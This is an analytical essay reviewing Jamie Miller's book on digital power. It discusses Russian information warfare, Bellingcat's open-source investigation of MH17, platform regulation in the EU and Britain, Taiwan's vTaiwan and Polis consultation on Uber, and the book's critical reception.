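They could not measure whether the posts worked. By Dahl's definition, the Chinese government had power over its officials, who were very unlikely to have written the posts otherwise. It had power over readers only if some of them would otherwise have protested or kept talking about the riots. The government also aimed the posts at its own population and used people already on its payroll to write them, so we can learn little from this case about whether dictatorships beat democracies when they attack each other.

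### What Gerasimov meant

Miller also took the Russian general Valery Gerasimov as a guide to the new kind of war. In 2013 Gerasimov published an article on the growing importance of non-military means in conflicts between states. After Russia seized Crimea the next year, many Western readers took the article for a plan, and Mark Galeotti, a British specialist on Russia, called it the "Gerasimov Doctrine" on his blog.

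Galeotti never meant the name literally, according to Riddle's *Russia's Armed Forces Under Gerasimov, the Man Without a Doctrine*, and he withdrew it in 2018. Automatic Ballpoint's *There is no 'new way of war'* (2018), a blog post published five months before Miller's book, quotes his explanation that the phrase suggested a disciplined state with a master plan, while he saw Russia as "an adhocracy" of feuding individuals.

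Fridman (2019), in *On the "Gerasimov Doctrine"*, reads the general differently. Gerasimov drew on the work of two other Russian officers and wrote for politicians who had begun to think that Russia could win conflicts without its army. He wanted them to keep funding it, and he wrote that the importance of armed forces was "not decreasing, but only growing". When Gerasimov spoke about war again in 2019, Western commentators concentrated on his remarks about information, which took up one short paragraph.

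Russia does use information as a weapon. Its official military doctrine of December 2014, which Miller quotes in the Carter-Ruck essay, lists information among the means of modern conflict, and is much better evidence for his argument than an article by a general defending his budget.

### Bellingcat and the missile launcher

In July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. Bellingcat, which Eliot Higgins had just founded, used social media posts and videos to track a Russian Buk missile launcher into the area and out again. Oikofuge singles out this case from the book's chapter on the media.

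The method requires patience more than secret access. An investigator compares the buildings, road signs and trees in a video with satellite pictures to work out where it was filmed. Shadows and the time of posting help him work out when. Arranging several sightings by time gives a route. Most of the people who filmed the launcher were not investigating anything, and a much smaller group analysed the material they supplied.

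Bellingcat used the same free services as Burim, but unlike him, its investigators cared where a picture came from. They published their sources, which let readers check more than professional journalists usually allow. A reader who doubted a location could look at the same video and satellite picture.

Bellingcat could not force Russia to act. After a long official investigation, a Dutch court in 2022 convicted three men, in their absence, of bringing down the aircraft, and Russia did not hand them over. But anyone with an internet connection could now compare the several other explanations Russian officials had offered for the crash with the route the launcher had taken.

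## Miller's remedies and how the book was received

Several of the remedies Miller proposed could not force anyone to act, a limit they shared with Bellingcat. On the day the book came out, Miller wrote on UnHerd that "we desperately need to build new cages for power". He named four: a Royal Society of Technologists, ethics designed into every platform, lessons in digital citizenship at school, and a large digital literacy programme in libraries. A month later *The Economist* published an interview with him under the headline "There is not enough control over the digital world".

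### The four new cages

The article gives each proposal only a few words, so readers have to work out for themselves who would do what.

A Royal Society of Technologists would be a response to Miller's complaint that professional standards are disappearing online. It would presumably resemble the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. Technologists would have to found it and agree on a code of conduct. The engineer who secretly showed Miller his algorithm might then have taken his worries to colleagues instead of a reporter. But the Royal Society cannot stop anyone from doing science, whereas Britain's General Medical Council can stop a doctor from practising because Parliament made registration a legal requirement. Without a similar law, a programmer expelled by the society could keep working, and his employer would lose nothing.

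Ethics by design means building restraint into a product so that the least scrupulous people no longer gain the most from clicks. Facebook, for instance, could have told a page's followers when the page changed owners, or removed those followers from the page. Either change would have hurt Burim, the clickbait seller in Kosovo, who bought most of his pages. Only the platforms can make such changes, and many would not, for reasons Miller gives in his account of competition. An unwilling company would have to adopt this remedy only if a law required it.

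The lessons and the library programme are for people who cannot judge what they see online. Governments would have to put digital citizenship on the curriculum, and councils would run the library courses. Neither measure would place any duty on a company or a foreign state. School lessons would also work slowly. Burim found readers worth having only from the age of 30, and a child who was 11 in 2018 will not reach that age until 2037. Libraries could reach adults sooner, but the people who sign up for a course on spotting false stories are probably not the ones who believe the most false stories.

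None of the four remedies would help a British police officer arrest a suspect abroad, or let MPs find out what the 77th Brigade was writing about them. Miller did not offer the remedies as a complete answer. He wanted "the whole fabric of rules, norms and laws" updated, and thought the hardest part would be doing it quickly enough.

### What lawmakers did instead

The European Union and Britain both chose to compel companies by law. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to elections and children. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires online services to act against illegal content and protect children from harmful material. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company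 up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is more.

These laws come closer to ethics by design than to Miller's other three proposals. Parliament wrote into the first section of the British act that services should be "safe by design". It also gave Ofcom new duties to promote media literacy, which is close to what Miller wanted from libraries. Neither law created a profession of technologists or was meant to restrain an army.

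The threat of a penalty has changed at least one product. In 2024 TikTok withdrew a scheme in the EU that rewarded people for watching videos, after the European Commission opened a case over the scheme. Fines have come more slowly. The Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020 and imposed the first fine under it, €120 million on X (formerly Twitter), in December 2025. Miller wanted the law to move as fast as the technology, and five years is slow by that standard.

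Companies that do no business in a country are even harder to regulate. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan, the message board whose users developed attention hacking, £20,000 for ignoring its requests for information. 4chan is American, and its lawyer said it would not pay. Ofcom can ask a court to order internet providers to block such a site, but this would punish British users as well as the owner.

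### Civic hacking in Taiwan

The book's most hopeful case is about helping people agree on a rule. Oikofuge takes from the Politics chapter that social media is good for starting a protest but very poor for working out what the protesters want. Miller found a possible answer in the work of Audrey Tang, a programmer who left school early and became Taiwan's digital minister in 2016.

Tang came from civic hacking, in which volunteers build software to improve how government works or how citizens take part in it. In 2012 Taiwan's government advertised an economic plan with a video saying that the plan was too complicated to explain. So many viewers reported the video that YouTube removed it, according to an UnHerd article on Tang that ends by promoting Miller's book. Four programmers then made an interactive picture of the national budget to show that ordinary people could follow it. Their movement,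 g0v, went on to build better versions of official websites, which people could reach by changing "gov" in the official address to "g0v", as Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* explains.

In March 2014 protesters occupied Taiwan's parliament because the ruling party had tried to push through a trade agreement with China without the review it had promised. g0v volunteers streamed the occupation to the crowd outside. Tang had provided an internet connection there the night before, and told Miller about leaving a phone behind to keep it running. SayIt's *BBC Click interview part 1* (2019) transcribes that conversation, which Miller recorded for the BBC.

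After the occupation, Jaclyn Tsai, a government minister, asked g0v for a way to discuss policy with the whole of society. She wanted to know how the government could write rules for people who worked from home and had no union, and why the founders of Taiwanese start-ups registered them in the Cayman Islands. The volunteers responded with vTaiwan, a series of consultations that they planned at open meetings over dinner every Wednesday. Tsai made sure that officials from the relevant ministries came when the volunteers wanted them.

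The Uber consultation took place in the summer of 2015, the year before Tang became a minister, although UnHerd presents it as the first real test of Tang's new team in government. Tang told Miller that vTaiwan had already helped change company law by then. Uber was the first subject to attract more comments than anyone could read.

### How Polis found agreement about Uber

The organisers first put facts on a public timeline and had others check them. Then they opened a four-week discussion on Polis, a program from a Seattle start-up. Taxi drivers, Uber drivers, passengers, officials and companies could write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's.

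On the consultation's page, *UberX 自用車載客* ("UberX, carrying passengers in private cars"), the organisers asked people to begin each statement with "I feel", to include only one feeling, and not to ask questions or answer anyone. Polis has no reply button, so no argument can build up under an insult and keep it in view. As Tang put it, there is "nowhere for troll to grab".

The software keeps a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. In simple terms, agreeing counts as 1, disagreeing as −1 and passing as 0. The software compares the rows and places people who vote alike close together on a map. It then marks out the clusters as groups, without anyone having to say which side they are on.

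According to Nishio's notes *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?*, which draw on an article by Tang, four groups in the Uber discussion soon merged into two. One group, with about 45% of the participants, gathered around a statement against Uber. The other preferred Uber to taxis.

Polis measures agreement within each group separately, so it could show what the two groups had in common, which an ordinary count of votes would have missed. Suppose one group has 70 people and the other 30. If everyone in the larger group accepts a statement and everyone in the smaller group rejects it, it has 70% support. So does a statement that 49 of the 70 and 21 of the 30 accept, but that statement has a majority in both groups. Later versions of Polis have a score that roughly multiplies the groups' rates of agreement, which gives the divisive statement about 0 (1 × 0) and the shared one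 about 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7).

Participants could see which statements did well with both groups, and they competed for more support by writing statements that the other side could accept too. Tang said the most popular statements usually started with about 60% support, and people then wrote more careful ones to try to beat them. By the fourth week, 95% of participants agreed that the government should use Uber's arrival to push the taxi industry to improve its management and quality, so that passengers and drivers would enjoy the same standard of service everywhere.

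That is an impressive figure, but the statement does not address the question that divided people, so someone who wanted to ban Uber and someone who used it every day could both agree with it. The two groups also agreed on more demanding points. They wanted insurance, fair taxation and professional licences for drivers. The demand for professional licences surprised even Uber, whose own drivers objected to its practice of letting people drive with ordinary ones.

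The organisers took the points of agreement to a public meeting, which they streamed online. The transcript on archive.tw (2015) records that Wang Mu-Heng, a transport ministry official, expected to give the official position but said he had also come to listen. Uber's representative promised to help all the company's drivers get professional licences. Tang thought this promise very important because Uber could not really go back on it once it was in the transcript.

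### How far it bound the government

UnHerd reports that on 23 May 2016 the government pledged to ratify every point of agreement from Polis. Taxis ordered through an app no longer had to be yellow and could operate freely if they did not charge less than the meter. Two months later, the new premier said that all important national issues should go through a similar process. By UnHerd's count, 19 subjects had gone through vTaiwan, and 16 of them had led to decisive government action.

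The success rate of 16 in 19 applies only to fairly technical questions on which ministers had asked for help. Most of the subjects concerned digital regulation, and only about a tenth of the results went to parliament, since most required changes to regulations rather than laws. Tang told Miller that vTaiwan was suitable only when the government did not yet know what it wanted, so officials with firm plans had no reason to use it.

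What happened to Uber afterwards is a better test. In a July 2016 interview (archive.tw, 2016), Tang said that the new government had added three measures to move Uber's drivers into legal local services. vTaiwan had not agreed to these, and Tang doubted that any of them would work alone, because the app could keep running without a company in Taiwan.

Fortune (2016) reported that by December 2016 the government had fined Uber NT$66.05 million for 465 violations. The average fine was about NT$142,000, close to the maximum of NT$150,000, yet Uber was still operating. Many of its drivers still had no proper licence, despite the promise at the public meeting. The cabinet now proposed raising the maximum to NT$25 million, about 167 times as much and the highest such fine in the world. Uber complained that the government had decided this "without consultation", less than half a year after the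 premier's promise.

The threat of larger fines, unlike the transcript, led Uber to stop its service in February 2017. *Uber's Taiwan Trauma* (2017), published by the American foreign policy institute FPRI, quotes the company's complaint that the government's measures threatened the interests of more than a million Taiwanese. Uber returned two months later, after what it called "constructive talks", as Toh (2017) reported in *Uber Is Back in Taiwan After a Two-Month Suspension*.

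The dispute returned in 2019, when the transport ministry proposed new rules for the rental cars used by Uber's drivers. The ministry allowed 60 days for comments, up from a week or two in the past, and Tang credits the protesters of 2014 with winning the longer period. But in *Government Must Bear Responsibility for Changing Rules*, Uber complained that the ministry wanted to hear from taxi companies and not from passengers, rental drivers or Uber itself. Uber had obvious reasons to say so, but if it was even partly right, a ministry that had once listened to everybody was again choosing whom to hear. In *Service Continues*, Uber insisted that it had no plans to become a taxi operator, though it later worked with licensed taxis in Taiwan.

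vTaiwan did change what the government did, and the rules on yellow paint are a modest example. It gave officials a set of proposals that they knew both sides could live with, which made it easier for them to act. It could not make the government keep to those proposals, and it could not make Uber obey them. For that Taiwan needed fines.

Tang's process also has a problem with who takes part. The few thousand people who voted often enough to appear on the Uber map were not chosen to represent the country. The organisers said they wanted to find a range of views, not to measure how many people held each one, so the 95% figure is not a measure of public opinion. UnHerd acknowledges that poorer people are the least likely to take part online, and that similar schemes elsewhere have sometimes become box-ticking exercises.

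### What the reviewers thought

Reviewers mostly enjoyed the reporting, but some found the book more alarming than others did. In the *Sunday Times*, Bryan Appleyard called it "a series of horror stories" about the internet, according to the extract on the publisher's page for the paperback. He thought Miller was especially good on Russian disinformation, which he described as an attempt to destroy belief rather than create it. *The Register*, a technology website, headlined Joe Fay's review "Not scared of tech yet? You haven't been paying attention". Oikofuge found the book "timely and balanced" because Miller also describes how the same technology might help control the new powers. Wendy Grossman reviewed it for ZDNet, another technology site.

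Beer liked the stories and the fresh detail Miller found in familiar places such as Facebook's campus. But he complained that the book has no clear sense of what power is, and this remains the most serious criticism. Miller's early discussion of writers on power only partly answers it, because those writers disagreed about what power is and Miller describes their views without choosing between them.

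Beer also thought Miller wrote too little about how new forms of power connect with older ones. This criticism is only partly fair. The cases of the BBC and the British Army show that old powers can adapt, but they do not explain why the BBC managed it while so many local newspapers closed.

Beer also noticed that Miller barely discusses ideology or hegemony, the kind of dominance that people accept because it seems natural to them. This criticism is harder to answer. Miller's powerful people usually do something visible, such as breaking into a laptop or buying an audience, but a company may not need to do anything so dramatic if its customers already think handing over their data is normal. Beer was naturally alert to this gap because his own book on data, capitalism and power was coming out that autumn.

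Kaucz recommended the book to lecturers for its up-to-date examples but thought it scattered some of its arguments across chapters. His main example was the chapter on warfare, which moves between armies, attention hacking and fact-checking but leaves the military side in the background. Miller could reply that these subjects now belong together, but he would then have to show how they are connected.

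### Endorsements and the Transmission Prize

The publisher's page prints extracts from reviews alongside endorsements, which publishers request, often from people who know the author, and print only if they are favourable. Jamie Bartlett, who co-founded Miller's research centre, called Miller's book "the best sort of tech book". David Omand, a former director of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, found it "highly readable and at times disturbing". He, Miller and Bartlett had written *#Intelligence*, a 2012 report on using social media for intelligence work. Greg Williams of *Wired* also endorsed the book, and the magazine's British edition published two of Miller's articles in 2018. The sociologist Anthony Giddens called the book "magisterial".

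The same page includes a shortened version of Beer's review. The publisher kept "highly readable" and Beer's remark that Miller was not attempting a new theory of power, but left out his objections.

Miller shared the 2019 Transmission Prize with Bartlett. Salon London, a company that organises evenings of talks, awards the prize each year for groundbreaking ideas and how people communicate them. Penguin also advertises Bartlett's book, *The People Vs Tech*, as the winner. Margaret Heffernan and Julian Baggini had shared the prize in 2015.

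The prize honours people who have spoken at Salon's events, and its founders sat on the 2014 jury, according to The Literary Platform's *Transmission Prize 2014 Shortlist Announced* (2013). The other judges included a theoretical physicist and a writer for the television quiz *QI*. The shortlist included a perfumer and a biologist. The prize is good evidence that Miller can explain his ideas to an audience, but it does very little to show that specialists had tested them.

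### Miller's later view

In February 2019 Salon London hosted a debate between the two winners on whether democracy would survive the internet. Bartlett doubted that a system of government so much older than big data and AI could cope. Miller took the hopeful side, arguing that some countries were already using technology to strengthen democracy. That summer he went to Taiwan for the BBC. *We dream of a consensus-based politics* (2019), a blog post about his report, notes that he looked at a consultation on electric vehicles as well as the one on Uber.

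In 2023 Miller still held that power is concentrating and diluting at once. This is hard to prove wrong because opposite events both fit it. If Google buys a rival, power has concentrated, and if a few amateurs expose a government's lie, it has diluted. Miller also told worried MPs that a state is far stronger than any company. That claim is easier to test, and it is supported by the case of Taiwan, where Uber suspended service for two months.
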